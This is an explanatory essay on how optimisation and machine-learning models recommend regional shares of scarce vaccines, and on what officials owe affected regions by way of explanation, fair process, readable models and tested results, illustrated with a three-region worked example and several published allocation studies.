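# What must be explained when AI recommends how to share scarce vaccines and medicines between regions

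## How a model arrives at regional shares of a scarce vaccine

When a country has less of a vaccine, medicine or diagnostic test than its people need, a health authority has to decide how much each region receives. The simplest method is pro rata allocation, which divides the supply in proportion to each region's population. The US federal government divided its early COVID-19 vaccine among the states this way. Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, and a few governments have adopted them, including Sierra Leone's for essential medicines. An allocation model uses data on regions to recommend how much of a scarce resource each should receive. It can be a one-line formula or a chain of programs in which machine learning predicts each region's need and an optimiser, a program that searches for the best division of the supply, computes the shares.

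Several audiences will want to know why the shares came out as they did, each for a different purpose. The official who signs the allocation has to decide whether to accept the figures or change them. A region that loses out will want to know what counted against it and whether the authority had its facts right. If someone sues, a court will ask whether the authority acted within its powers and on relevant grounds. The public will want to know whether the rule is fair.

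Explaining a result means showing how it came about, while justifying it means showing why it is right to act on it. An authority may be able to trace every step of a calculation and still have no good answer when a region asks why anyone should calculate that way. People who have thought about the problem disagree over what would justify acting on the result. Some hold that officials owe reasons and a fair process, some that people must be able to read the model itself, some that tested results are enough, and some that an explanation can come after the decision.

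### Three regions and 150,000 doses

Suppose a ministry has 150,000 doses for three regions of equal population. North has 60,000 older residents, East 100,000 and South 140,000. Only older residents will receive doses, and there are enough for half of them. The ministry's epidemiologists estimate that 1,000 doses avert 4 deaths in North, 3 in East and 2 in South. Here are four ways to divide the supply.

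| Rule | North | East | South | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 450 |
| By number of older residents | 30,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 | 410 |
| Maximise deaths averted | 60,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 510 |
| Maximise, with a floor of 20,000 per region | 60,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 | 490 |

Pro rata allocation requires only a census. Any region can check its share with one division, and no region can gain by disputing an epidemiologist's estimate. Sharing by number of older residents gives every older person the same one-in-two chance of a dose, wherever they live. This rule prevents fewer deaths than pro rata allocation, even though it seems better targeted, because it moves doses to South, where each dose prevents the fewest deaths.

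The argument for maximising is that a death averted in North counts as much as one averted in South, so averting 510 deaths is better than averting 450. But South's 140,000 older residents then get no doses, although vaccinating all of them would avert 280 deaths. With a floor, South gets 20,000 doses that would otherwise have gone to East. Each thousand then averts 2 deaths instead of 3, so 20 fewer deaths are averted overall. A minister might still defend the floor because it keeps South's clinics open and its people willing to accept the next allocation, or simply because no region should be left with nothing.

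All of these reasons have some merit, and more data would not settle which should take priority. The table shows how many lives would be lost by following each rule, but not whether guaranteeing South its minimum is worth 20 lives. The estimates also don't show why doses avert more deaths in North, which many people would want to know. North's figure would be 4 whether the reason was poor hospitals or an early end to restrictions. North seems to have a stronger claim if its hospitals are poor. If it lifted its restrictions early, South may object that it is getting fewer doses because it was more cautious.

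An optimisation model's objective is the quantity it maximises or minimises, and its constraints are the limits its recommendation must respect. With doses counted in thousands, the maximising rule is to make 4N + 3E + 2S as large as possible, subject to N + E + S being at most 150 and no region receiving more doses than it has older residents. The solution is to fill North first, where a dose does the most good, and then give East whatever is left. The floor adds the constraint that N, E and S must each be at least 20.

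This model is readable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to result. Many allocation models are not, and for those an authority may use an added explanation (or post-hoc explanation), which a separate method or text produces after the output. One common form is feature attribution, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input. It might show how much of South's low estimate of 2 came from its infection rate and how much from the state of its hospitals. Another form, a counterfactual explanation, states what would have had to differ for the result to change. Under the maximising rule, South's estimate would have had to exceed 3. At 3.1, South would receive all 90,000 of East's doses.

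Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output. If the ministry told South that it received nothing because its clinics lacked refrigerators, when the cause was that 2 is less than 3, the explanation would be unfaithful even if everyone accepted it. Good explanations should also help the signing official develop warranted trust, which means relying more on a recommendation when it is good and less when it is bad. Such an official would sign the 510-death plan if the estimates were sound, but not if a clerk had typed 2 instead of 3.

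### From regional data to a signature

The example starts with finished figures. In practice, people make choices at every step in producing the shares, and many of them are not officials.

Statisticians first decide which figures stand for a region and how to fill gaps in them. Jozani, Sageer and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive and Fair Epidemic Resource Allocation Through an Integrated Supply Chain Framework*, built a model of vaccine distribution across US states and counties, and allowed for 50 per cent under-reporting when fitting it to case records. Some such correction is necessary, but if every region gets the same one, a region that tests less than its neighbours will still look healthier than it is. A losing region can fairly ask what figures the authority used for it, how old they were, and how many cases they probably missed.

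Modellers next forecast each region's need, because doses protect people against future disease. Jozani and colleagues used SARIMA, a time-series method that projects past trends and seasonal cycles forward, and found it more reliable over short periods and in more stable regions. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the regions with the most erratic outbreaks.

An official choosing a forecast has reason to ask how well it would guide the division of supplies, as well as how accurate it is. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and Rogers, 2023) scored forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations in the United States by how much need would go unmet if limited medical resources were divided as each forecast recommended. The resulting ranking could differ substantially from the ranking by a standard measure of accuracy. The three regions show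 how this can happen. If the epidemiologists overestimate all three benefits by half, their forecast is badly wrong, but the maximising rule still yields the right shares. A much smaller error that puts South above East sends 90,000 doses to the wrong place.

Then someone must set the objective. A modeller who needs something to minimise may well have chosen it already, though one would expect a minister to decide. The usual choices are deaths and infections, and minimising one can conflict with minimising the other. *When is vaccine prioritization worth optimizing?* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the division of a fixed vaccine supply between age groups. As the disease becomes more transmissible, the best plan shifts from vaccinating people with many contacts, which slows the spread, to vaccinating older people, who are most likely to die. The shift happens at a lower level of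 transmissibility if the aim is to prevent deaths than if it is to prevent infections. Between those two levels, the plan that minimises deaths leads to extra infections, and vice versa.

The shift can be abrupt. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the death-minimising plan changed from covering a mixture of ages to concentrating on the old as the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects in a population without immunity, rose from 1.70 to 1.74. Few health ministries could tell those two values apart in the middle of an outbreak. Near the switching point the two plans avert almost the same number of deaths, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the total, but it matters a great deal to the people included in only one of them. The study compared ages, not regions, but a regional optimiser can face the same near-tie, and an official who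 sees only "the optimum" will not know that a very different plan performed almost as well.

They also propose that, before optimising anything, an authority compare the best and worst outcomes that the same supply could produce. In the three-region example, the worst plan fills South first and averts 310 deaths, 200 fewer than the best plan. Where the difference is small, many rules do about equally well, and the ministry loses little by choosing one that people can understand.

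Authorities often have several aims at once, and modellers then combine them into one objective by giving each a weight. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling* (Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues, 2025) did this openly for a model of COVID-19 vaccination in Melbourne. It gave weights to total days in hospital, to equality between younger and older people in the burden of infection, and to equality between them in the burden of vaccine side effects. Across nearly the whole range of weights, one of only two plans was best. Once the weight on equal side effects rose past roughly a tenth, the recommendation jumped from vaccinating everyone to vaccinating about 30 per cent of those under 70, and total days in hospital went up. A model can also make groups more equal by leaving one of them worse off. This happened in a version with a far more infectious virus,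 where giving almost all the weight to equal infection burdens led the model to withhold vaccine from the younger group.

Zarebski and colleagues say explicitly that their method offers no guidance on which weights to use. Zachreson, Savulescu and colleagues argued earlier, in *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* (2024), that epidemic models imply priorities of this kind even when nobody states them, and that modellers should make them explicit in consultation with communities and policymakers. It is therefore fair to ask who chose any given objective and whether that person had the authority to do so.

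Some constraints are facts, such as the number of doses that exist. Others are policy choices that look like logistics. Jozani and colleagues limit each state's vaccinations to the expected demand there, which keeps doses from going to waste where people are reluctant to take them. But the limit also lowers a state's share because of reluctance today, when the authority might have preferred to send the doses and spend money on persuasion. Wyoming, for example, had a relatively high infection score, and its recommended share rose when the modellers relaxed the limits. For each constraint, an official can ask whether it reflects a fact or a decision, and what loosening it slightly would do. In the example, lowering South's floor by 1,000 doses would save one life.

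Analysts make choices that can alter the result even in the optimiser, which seems to be the most mechanical part. Large problems may take too long to solve exactly. One version of the US model could not be solved for the whole country within twelve hours, and Jozani and colleagues wrote shortcuts that break the problem into smaller pieces. For another version, the full calculation took up to ten hours, while the shortcut took about 13 seconds. In an emergency, that difference may decide whether anyone uses the model. Analysts should be asked whether the shares follow from the objective or from the shortcut.

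Finally, the recommendation reaches an official, and its form matters. An optimiser produces one plan, and anyone who dislikes it has to argue against a number. Trejo, Hung and Matrajt (2023), in *Covid19Vaxplorer*, describe an online tool that lets officials compare plans of their own. The official enters several candidate plans for a country or region, specifying how many doses each age group gets and whether they are first vaccinations or boosters, and the tool simulates deaths, hospitalisations and cases under each. The official still writes the plan, but the tool can't identify a better one that nobody entered. Officials can also be involved earlier. *Participatory Mathematical Modeling Approach for Policymaking* recounts how Jordan's health minister took part in the first meeting on method when the country began modelling its COVID-19 epidemic. A minister involved at that stage is better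 placed to answer for the model's objective than one who first sees the regional shares on the day of signing.

### Two published regional models

Shayegh, Andreu-Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritizing COVID-19 vaccine allocation in resource poor settings*, propose a framework that they call the 3Vs, for vulnerability, vaccination and values, and illustrate it with Kenya. Their starting point is that age, the usual guide to COVID-19 risk, says less in a young population, where poverty and distance from a clinic may matter more. A panel of experts picks the factors that make an area vulnerable and rates their importance in ordinary phrases such as "very important". Software turns the phrases into ranges of numbers, reconciles the disagreements and produces a weight for each factor, and the weighted factors add up to a vulnerability index for each area. An area's share of each batch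 is then proportional to its unvaccinated population multiplied by its index:

doses for area i = batch size × (Pᵢ × Vᵢ) ÷ (sum of P × V over all areas)

After each batch, the model updates both figures and repeats the calculation. This is the same kind of rule as sharing by number of older residents. If "vulnerable" meant "older" in the three-region example, the Kenyan formula would give exactly 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000.

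Its stated aim is to minimise average vulnerability across the country, weighted by population. This aim probably does not determine the formula, because the update step treats every dose as removing one vulnerable person from the unvaccinated. If the weights are the unvaccinated populations, the national average falls by the same amount however the authority divides the batch, provided that no area receives more doses than it has vulnerable people. The case for the proportional split rests on the idea that areas should advance together, which is a view about fairness and needs to be defended as one.

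To demonstrate the method, Shayegh and colleagues used an existing 19-factor index of social vulnerability for Kenya's sub-counties. They estimated that about 450,000 (45 per cent) of the roughly one million doses in the actual rollout up to October 2021 had gone to socially vulnerable people. Under the 3Vs, all of the doses would have gone to them, a gain of 550,000, but the method assumes this 100 per cent figure. The comparison ignores hesitancy and the difficulty of reaching people, and it sets a plan that works perfectly against a rollout limited by existing roads and clinics. Their maps show parts of the north-east with high vulnerability and few health facilities to deliver the doses. They call the example stylised, and they want people to stay involved in the parts of the process that use AI.

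The US model of Jozani and colleagues is much larger. It covers the 50 states and Washington, DC, down to counties and pharmacies, for the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination from December 2020. It combines a simulation of the epidemic in each state with the supply chain that carries the doses, and its main objective is to minimise infections rather than deaths. The modellers chose infections because they thought these reflect vaccination policy more directly and are less affected by the quality of health care. They then applied a death rate to the infections averted to get their headline estimate of more than 30,000 lives saved.

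The objective includes terms for equity as well as infections. One raises the smallest share per head that any state receives. In one version of the model, another term reduces the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of doses per head between counties. A second version replaces the Gini term with priority weights for counties, which combine a government index of social vulnerability, the initial infection rate and population. The modellers express each of the three as a distance above or below the average, square the distances, add them and take the square root. Because squaring removes the minus sign, the formula as printed ranks a county far below average on vulnerability as high as one equally far above it, unless the code adjusts the scores first. A county health officer could notice this with simple arithmetic if the authority had published the formula.

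The modellers give each term a numerical weight, which they say reflects policymakers' preferences, and the results depend on these weights. Using the shortcut for the second version, they estimated 1.69 million fewer infections than the 23.4 million that actually occurred. When they raised the weight on the smallest state share from 1 to 1,000, the estimated reduction grew to 2.30 million. They had not expected more equity to reduce infections. They suggest that the shortcut plans one period at a time and tends to concentrate doses in the current hot spots, and that a strong minimum share limits this. If so, the gain may be due as much to how the shortcut works as to equity.

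Changing a constraint reversed the result for California. When the modellers capped each state at the number of doses it had actually administered, they found that the real distribution had left California with the largest shortfall of any state and given Texas a million doses too many. In discussing the run without those caps, they place California among the states that had received too much, because its stay-at-home orders had made its outbreak less urgent. California's health department would have wanted to know which run the federal government was looking at.

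Neither model has been used to divide real doses, so no region has yet lost doses because of one and asked why. The Kenyan figures come from a calculation on a map, and the American ones come from a computer simulation of a past epidemic that assumes people do not travel between states and need only one dose. The figures show what each rule would recommend if its assumptions held.

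## The view that officials owe reasons and a fair process

Suppose the ministry adopts the plan that averts 510 deaths, and South's health director asks why the region's 140,000 older residents will get no doses. The ministry could show that a dose does less good in South than in East, but the director was asking why the ministry counts only deaths averted. More detail about the optimiser would not answer that question, so explaining how a model works is not enough to justify what it recommends.

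Those who think officials owe reasons and a fair process hold that such a description is not necessary either. Committees shared out scarce medicines long before optimisers existed, and no committee member can fully explain the thinking behind his or her vote. A losing region could fairly demand a reason it could accept as relevant and a way to contest the decision. On this view, it can demand the same when a model is used to calculate the shares. An authority that meets this demand has justified the shares, even if nobody in South can follow the software.

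In *Accountability for reasonableness*, the philosopher Norman Daniels (2000) argues that a fair process matters because people can agree on one even when they have no agreed standard for the right outcome. Several countries with universal health coverage set up national commissions to state the principles of rationing, but critics found the results too general and unclear to use. Reasonable people also disagree about the principles. Some give more priority to the worst off than others do, and some refuse to let many small benefits outweigh a few large ones.

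*Response to critics of open and inclusive fair processes*, a defence of fair process in health financing, argues that officials owe the public reasons and a fair process even when they are confident they have found the fairest plan. The public may not know why the plan is fair, and needs assurance that the decision rests on impartial grounds and does not serve a particular group. South's director, looking at a plan that supplies North first, would want that assurance.

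### Four conditions for an allocation model

Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed the accountability for reasonableness framework. In *Accountability for reasonableness: an update*, Daniels and Sabin (2008) state its four conditions. The grounds for decisions must be public, the reasons must be ones that stakeholders can agree are relevant, new evidence and arguments must be able to change the decision, and something must enforce the other three conditions. Whatever the process, decisions must also meet requirements of justice, such as non-discrimination. The framework grew out of decisions about which treatments to fund, but each condition has a fairly clear counterpart for an allocation model.

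To meet the publicity condition, a ministry could publish a statement with every set of shares, giving the objective, the weights, the constraints, each region's data and the grounds for each choice. Releasing the source code would not be enough, because code doesn't give the reasons for the weights it contains. Daniels writes, "There must be no secrets where justice is involved", and a contract that let a software supplier keep the weights confidential would clearly fail the condition. Publication reveals less about how a machine-learned forecast was reached. *Explanation and the right to explanation* distinguishes systems that are opaque because their owners keep them secret from systems that even their designers cannot understand. If a forecast comes from the second kind, the ministry can still publish why it relies on the forecast and how often it has been wrong.

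A reason can meet the relevance condition even when people disagree about how much it matters. South, for example, can accept that deaths averted are a relevant reason and still think that a minimum share matters more. For each term and constraint in the model, the ministry could add a sentence naming the health need it serves. The cap that Jozani and colleagues placed on each state's doses would meet the condition, since preventing waste is a relevant reason, but a weight that someone chose because it produced a neat map would not.

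Revision and appeal require a procedure for handling complaints, not just an email address to send them to. If a region says that its count of older residents comes from an old census, a small office could check this within days, correct the entry and rerun the model. A complaint about the model's objective has to go to whoever chose it, and can probably affect only later batches. When supply is fixed, any doses that South wins on appeal come from another region, so the procedure must give the other regions notice and a hearing too.

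Jansen, Baltussen and Bærøe argue that authorities have a special duty to account to people whom a decision may harm. They want authorities to identify these people in advance and include them meaningfully in the process. Identifying them is easier when a model draws up the plan than when a committee does. The ministry can run the model before adopting the plan, list every region that would get less than its pro rata share, and contact South first.

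Enforcement requires an auditor outside the modelling team who reruns the published rule on the published data, compares the result with the doses that left the warehouse, and asks about every difference. Health systems often have nothing like this. *How Are New Vaccines Prioritized in Low-Income Countries*, a study of how Uganda introduced two vaccines, found no explicit way to appeal other than complaining through the media, and nobody specifically responsible for ensuring a fair process. Uganda had tried to meet the conditions but had not fully met any of them.

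### Reasons owed for a computer's output

Philosophers writing about algorithms have reached a similar position. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that decision-makers must justify an automated system's outputs to the people affected. Reasonable people disagree about whether a system is accurate enough to rely on and whether it is fair, so Binns turns to public reason, the idea that rules binding on everyone need grounds that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their other beliefs. On this view, a ministry that uses a machine-learned estimate of need would have to defend its standard of proof to the regions, not just report that its data scientists were satisfied.

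Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations of both the rules that produced a decision and what justifies those rules. This right protects their interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent their interests to an institution and to act on an understanding of its rules. Her argument gives some reason to doubt the claim that mechanics are unnecessary. South can't appeal against its estimate of 2 deaths averted per thousand doses unless it knows that the estimate decided its share. It needs to know the rule and its own inputs, though perhaps not the inner workings of the forecast. Similarly, a litigant can challenge an expert witness with better evidence without knowing how the expert thinks.

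Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. They also reject the version of the right based on public reason. They accept that explanations are sometimes important, but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or misdirected. This is a stronger objection to Vredenburgh's position than to Daniels and Sabin's. A ministry can have a duty to publish its grounds because its decisions would otherwise lack legitimacy, whether or not any resident of South has a right to an individual explanation.

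### How the US committee's principles became a protocol

In 2020 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had to recommend who should get the first COVID-19 vaccines. *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies* (McClung, Chamberland and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles: maximise benefits and minimise harms, promote justice, mitigate health inequities, and promote transparency. Each comes with questions, such as whether the plan and its methods are publicly available and how the committee would revise the plan in response to new information. The committee did well by the standard of publicity, since it met in public, posted its minutes and took comments from anyone.

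The principles were much less useful for deciding who went first. The committee considered health care personnel (21 million people), other essential workers (87 million), adults with high-risk conditions (over 100 million) and people aged 65 or over (53 million). Supply in the first weeks would cover about 20 million people. McClung and colleagues found that the substantive principles supported all four groups. The committee never ranked the goals, and McClung and colleagues noted that it is hard to choose between deserving groups without such a ranking.

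Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, accept the principles and argue that the resulting protocol contradicted them in four places:

- The committee defined health care personnel so broadly that laboratory researchers far from any patient qualified, while more than half of the distributed doses sat in freezers in January 2021.
- It used an age of 75 to identify people at high risk in the second phase, although about half of all deaths had occurred below that age. About 10 per cent of white Americans were over the line, against under 5 per cent of minorities.
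- It did not recommend sending more vaccine to places at higher risk.
- It gave almost no guidance on whom to vaccinate first within a phase, although phases ran to as many as 129 million people. Many health departments fell back on first come, first served, which favoured people with free time and a good internet connection.

The complaint about place bears directly on regional shares. In the first wave, daily deaths ranged from more than 800 in New York to one in Vermont. Yet the federal government kept dividing vaccine between states by population, even during a later surge concentrated in a few of them, and the health secretary called this fair. Parker and colleagues say that it was inconsistent with all of the committee's principles. That seems too strong, because McClung and colleagues explain justice partly as an equal opportunity for everyone to be vaccinated, and someone could defend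 dividing vaccine by population on that basis. But the availability of this defence supports the critics' more general diagnosis. The committee neither ranked nor weighted its principles, so someone could defend almost any protocol by citing one of them. It also did not use simulations to compare how many lives different cut-offs would save, although it used modelling for questions such as vaccine side effects.

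### How a principle becomes a term in a formula

An optimiser will not run until someone has supplied the weights that the committee left out. Keithley, Bonner and Pemmaraju (2025), in *Models and Algorithms for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Vaccine Allocation*, supply them for a framework that the US National Academies published in 2020, whose ethical principles are maximum benefit, equal concern and the mitigation of health inequities. They tell the model to choose the allocation x that maximises

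g(x) − α × d(x)

Here g is the proportion of infections the allocation averts, and d measures disparity. The modellers compute d by dividing the infection rate in a group the authority wants to protect by the rate among everyone else, and they count any result below 1 as 1. The number α sets how much disparity matters.

Turning "mitigate health inequities" into d required several choices that could have been made differently. One was the protected group, which in the main experiment was people living in the most socially vulnerable census tracts of Johnson County, Iowa, about 11 per cent of the population. The modellers measured infections instead of doses, reasoning that the public cares most about outcomes. They compared infection rates by ratio instead of difference, so rates of 2 and 1 per cent are treated as just as unequal as rates of 40 and 20 per cent. Because d never falls below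 1, leaving the protected group better off than its neighbours does not improve the measure, which rules out compensation for past neglect. There is no separate term for equal concern, though counting every infection alike may express it.

Keithley and colleagues compared the results with α set at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If 100,000 people would catch the disease without a vaccine, an α of 0.1 means accepting up to 10,000 more infections to bring the ratio down from 2 to 1, and an α of 0.5 means accepting up to 50,000. A statement of reasons ought to spell out this trade-off, because a minister could defend or refuse it, but few would recognise it from the value of α alone.

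In the simulations, including the disparity term raised infections by far less than that, at most 3 per cent across supplies covering up to half the population. Even with only enough vaccine for 5 per cent of people, the term lowered the ratio from 1.4 to 1. The simulations assume that everyone offered a dose takes it and that the vaccine works perfectly, which would not be true in real vulnerable districts.

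In another experiment, Keithley and colleagues made plans using a disease model that left out the effects of social vulnerability, then tested them in a fuller model that included those effects. The protected group's infection rate rose to as much as about three times everyone else's, and the gap grew as supply increased. Including disparity in the objective helped very little, presumably because the planning model contained almost no disparity to reduce. The size of the gap depends on how strongly the fuller model ties vulnerability to infection. A ministry could have published this objective and truthfully pointed to its equity term, even though the resulting shares did almost nothing for equity.

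### Justification by axioms

Economists connect reasons to shares more strictly. They write each requirement as an axiom, a precise condition that any acceptable method must meet, and prove which methods meet them all. In *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses*, Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2022) do this for several territories whose residents fall into ranked priority classes, such as health workers first and the over-80s second.

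The Priority-Equality protocol is provably the only method that satisfies two axioms. Under "Prioritizing According To Needs", if a class in any territory gets less than it asked for, no lower-priority class in any territory gets anything. Under "Treating Equal People Equally", a class has the same vaccination rate in every territory. The first axiom requires the authority to supply the classes in order of priority across all territories together, which determines the total for each class. The second then requires it to divide each total in proportion to the size of the class in each territory.

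Their example has 60 vaccinations for two territories, A and B, with A holding two thirds of the population.

| | A, first class | A, second class | B, first class | B, second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People claiming a vaccination | 17 | 64 | 23 | 16 |
| Shares by population, then by class | 17 | 23 | 20 | 0 |
| Priority-Equality | 17 | 16 | 23 | 4 |

Dividing by population first, as the European Union did, violates both axioms. Region A vaccinates 23 people from the second class while three people from the first class in region B go without, and anyone in B could improve their chances by moving to A. The Priority-Equality protocol avoids both problems, and an official can give the reason for every number in its row.

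This is probably as close as an authority can get to deriving shares from stated reasons. Because the proof shows that only one method satisfies the axioms, any further promise, such as a minimum share for every region, either already holds under that method or requires the authority to give up an axiom.

But the result depends on the classes, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take as given. If all older residents of the three regions form one class, the protocol divides the doses in proportion to each region's number of older residents, which averts the fewest deaths of the four plans. If the ministry instead ranks people by expected benefit, older people in North form the first class, those in East the second and those in South the third. The same protocol then yields the plan that averts the most deaths and leaves South with nothing. Both plans satisfy both axioms, so South's objection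 is to how the classes were drawn up, which the theorem does not address. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that their method suits cases where the ranking is uncontroversial. They also acknowledge that putting health workers first sends more vaccine to countries that already have more health workers.

### Disagreement, haste and reasons that do not match

Reasonable people disagree about how to rank the classes and which α to choose, and critics doubt that a fair process can settle these questions. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that the relevance condition admits almost any consideration. His example is NICE, the body that recommends which treatments Britain's National Health Service should cover, and which Daniels treats as a success for the framework. Its committees may weigh cost-effectiveness against severity, innovation, disadvantage,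 the special claims of children and more. Without a rule for trading these off, committee members fall back on intuition, which they cannot fully explain, and lobbying or habit can decide the matter without anyone noticing. *The ethical canary* adds that people also disagree about which procedures are fair. For example, South might want one vote per region, while a more populous region might want one vote per resident.

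Rand replies in *Priority setting on the path to universal health care* that reasonable disagreement does not make a decision illegitimate, though relying on unreasonable reasons would. Daniels never promised to have principles ready in advance, and expects societies to work them out over time as they face real cases. Neither reply fully answers Badano's point about hidden weighing. An allocation model may do better than a committee, since anyone can read and dispute its numerical weights once the authority publishes them. Someone may still have chosen a weight by intuition, but it can no longer change from one region to the next without leaving a trace. However, the weight must be set before the first batch is allocated, so the authority cannot wait for principles to develop as Daniels expects. If the process ends with a list of relevant principles, as the US committee's did, a modeller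 will choose the weight.

Emergencies create a more practical difficulty, because an appeal that takes two months is useless in a wave that lasts six weeks. A working group in Toronto adapted the framework for pandemics after the 2002–03 SARS outbreak. Under its version, decisions should be reasonable, open, inclusive, responsive and accountable, where responsive means that decisions are reconsidered as information arrives. *Voluntariness or legal obligation* (Voit, Timmermann and colleagues, 2023) applies this version to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines between countries. It finds that COVAX reacted late as vaccination rates diverged and could not enforce its participants' commitments. So even the lighter requirement to reconsider decisions is hard to meet quickly.

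Defenders can answer that much of the process can take place before the emergency. Supady, Bode and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural justice and egalitarian principles for rationing decisions in the COVID-19 crisis*, wanted jury-style committees with public participation to ration artificial heart-lung support. A health ministry could appoint such a panel between emergencies to settle the objective and the weights. Vaccine also arrives in batches, so a successful appeal can correct how the next batch is shared, though this doesn't help someone who dies before then. The ministry could hold back 5 per cent of each batch for urgent corrections, but in the example that is 7,500 doses, enough to avert about 22 deaths in East, and delay also does harm.

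This view is hardest to defend if officials give good reasons through a good process but something else determines the shares. Parker and colleagues suspect that the US committee favoured health workers partly out of reciprocity, a debt owed to people who take risks for others, although reciprocity was not among its principles. In the Iowa experiment, a similar mismatch between stated and actual reasons arose inside a model without anyone intending it. Defenders can reply that enforcement is meant to catch such mismatches. An auditor can remove a stated reason from the model and see whether the shares change. Without the floor, South's share falls from 20,000 doses to none, so the floor had the effect the ministry claimed. This check would expose a term with no effect, but not a disease model that understates the risk in poor districts. To find that error, the auditor would have to compare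 the model's predictions with the infections that followed. Defenders can accept all of this and still maintain that South's director need not understand the model, as long as someone independent of the ministry can test it.

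## The views that the model must be readable or must be proven in use

An independent tester could check the ministry's model by reading it or by comparing its predictions with what later happened. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks models used for high-stakes decisions should be readable from the start. The philosopher Alex John London thinks good results in careful tests matter more than an account of how a model reaches them. Both wrote mainly about predictions for individuals, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a patient has a disease. Regional allocation also relies on predictions, but it gives one group doses that another group wanted, which affects how far each view applies.

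### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. The usual remedy is to add an explanation, often a simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong", because if the imitation matched the original everywhere, the readable copy could replace it. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the explanation doesn't show which ones. A government dividing vaccine among 50 states and Washington, DC, would then give about five wrong explanations, and every state could suspect that it had received one.

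An imitation can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may never have used race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that were based on them. Similarly, if a health ministry's forecast used distance to a hospital, and a minority lived mostly in remote districts, an imitation might reproduce South's low figure from the minority's share of the population, giving South a false and inflammatory explanation.

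Rudin also has practical worries. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, nearly three quarters of the forms will contain at least one error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider for themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A health officer who learns that a region's main hospital has flooded faces the same difficulty. Unless the officer can see whether the model counts hospital beds, he or she has no good way to decide how far to adjust the region's share.

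Rudin says that black boxes, which people usually defend as more accurate, often have no such advantage on data in tables with meaningful columns. Most of what a ministry knows about its regions is data of this kind. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, which improved the predictions by considerably more than that. She therefore considers a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

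Rudin's argument has weak points. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, points out that many of her examples of harm involve black boxes that failed, rather than added explanations that misled people. It also notes that the problem in many of these examples was secrecy. Rudin says that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. A ministry can end secrecy by publishing its model, without simplifying it.

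An explanation that is wrong in some places can still be useful. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, compares added explanations to the ideal gas law, which simplifies how real gases behave but still helps people understand them. Scientists have tested the gas law and know roughly when it fails, and Holm accepts that added explanations have yet to meet that standard. Rudin's objection therefore still has force for a region that receives only one explanation and can't check it.

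### Point scores, rule lists and short trees

Rudin recommends models that look like ones people used to write by hand, such as a rule list, which is a series of if–then statements. Her example predicts that a released prisoner will be arrested again within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A reader can also see at once that it treats young men more harshly than young women, and can object.

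The plan with a floor for the three regions can be written as a rule list too:

1. Give every region 20,000 doses.
2. Give more to the region where a dose averts the most deaths, until it has one for every older resident.
3. Do the same for the next region, and continue until the doses run out.

Following these steps gives the same shares as the optimiser, but the steps take the estimates of 4, 3 and 2 deaths averted as given. If a neural network produced those estimates, the ministry could read the rule for dividing doses but not the network, and Rudin's standard applies to both.

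A point score adds up small whole numbers. Rudin's example adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about a prisoner, and converts totals from −1 to 4 into risks from 11.9 to 95.3 per cent. A ministry could score regions similarly. Suppose each region starts with one point and gains another if it has few hospital beds for its population, another if most older residents live over an hour from a hospital, and another if admissions have doubled in a fortnight. North meets all three conditions and scores 4, East scores 3 and South scores 2. If the ministry multiplies each score by the number of older residents and divides the doses in proportion, North gets about 43,900, East 54,900 and South 51,200. If South then proves that someone overcounted its hospital beds, its score rises to 3 and its share to about 65,600. South's director can work out with a pocket calculator that the mistake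 deprived the region of about 14,400 doses.

A short decision tree sorts cases by the answers to a few questions, taken in order. *The effectiveness, equity and explainability of health service resource allocation* (Van de Klundert, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the mobile teams that bring family planning services to remote places in Uganda. A team has around 220 working days a year and must decide how often to visit each site. The tree assigns each site to a visit frequency, for example every month, every three months or every six months, based on the average number of clients it has had per visit. Earlier research on three African countries estimated that going from monthly to six-monthly visits cuts the number of client visits in a year by 73 to 82 per cent.

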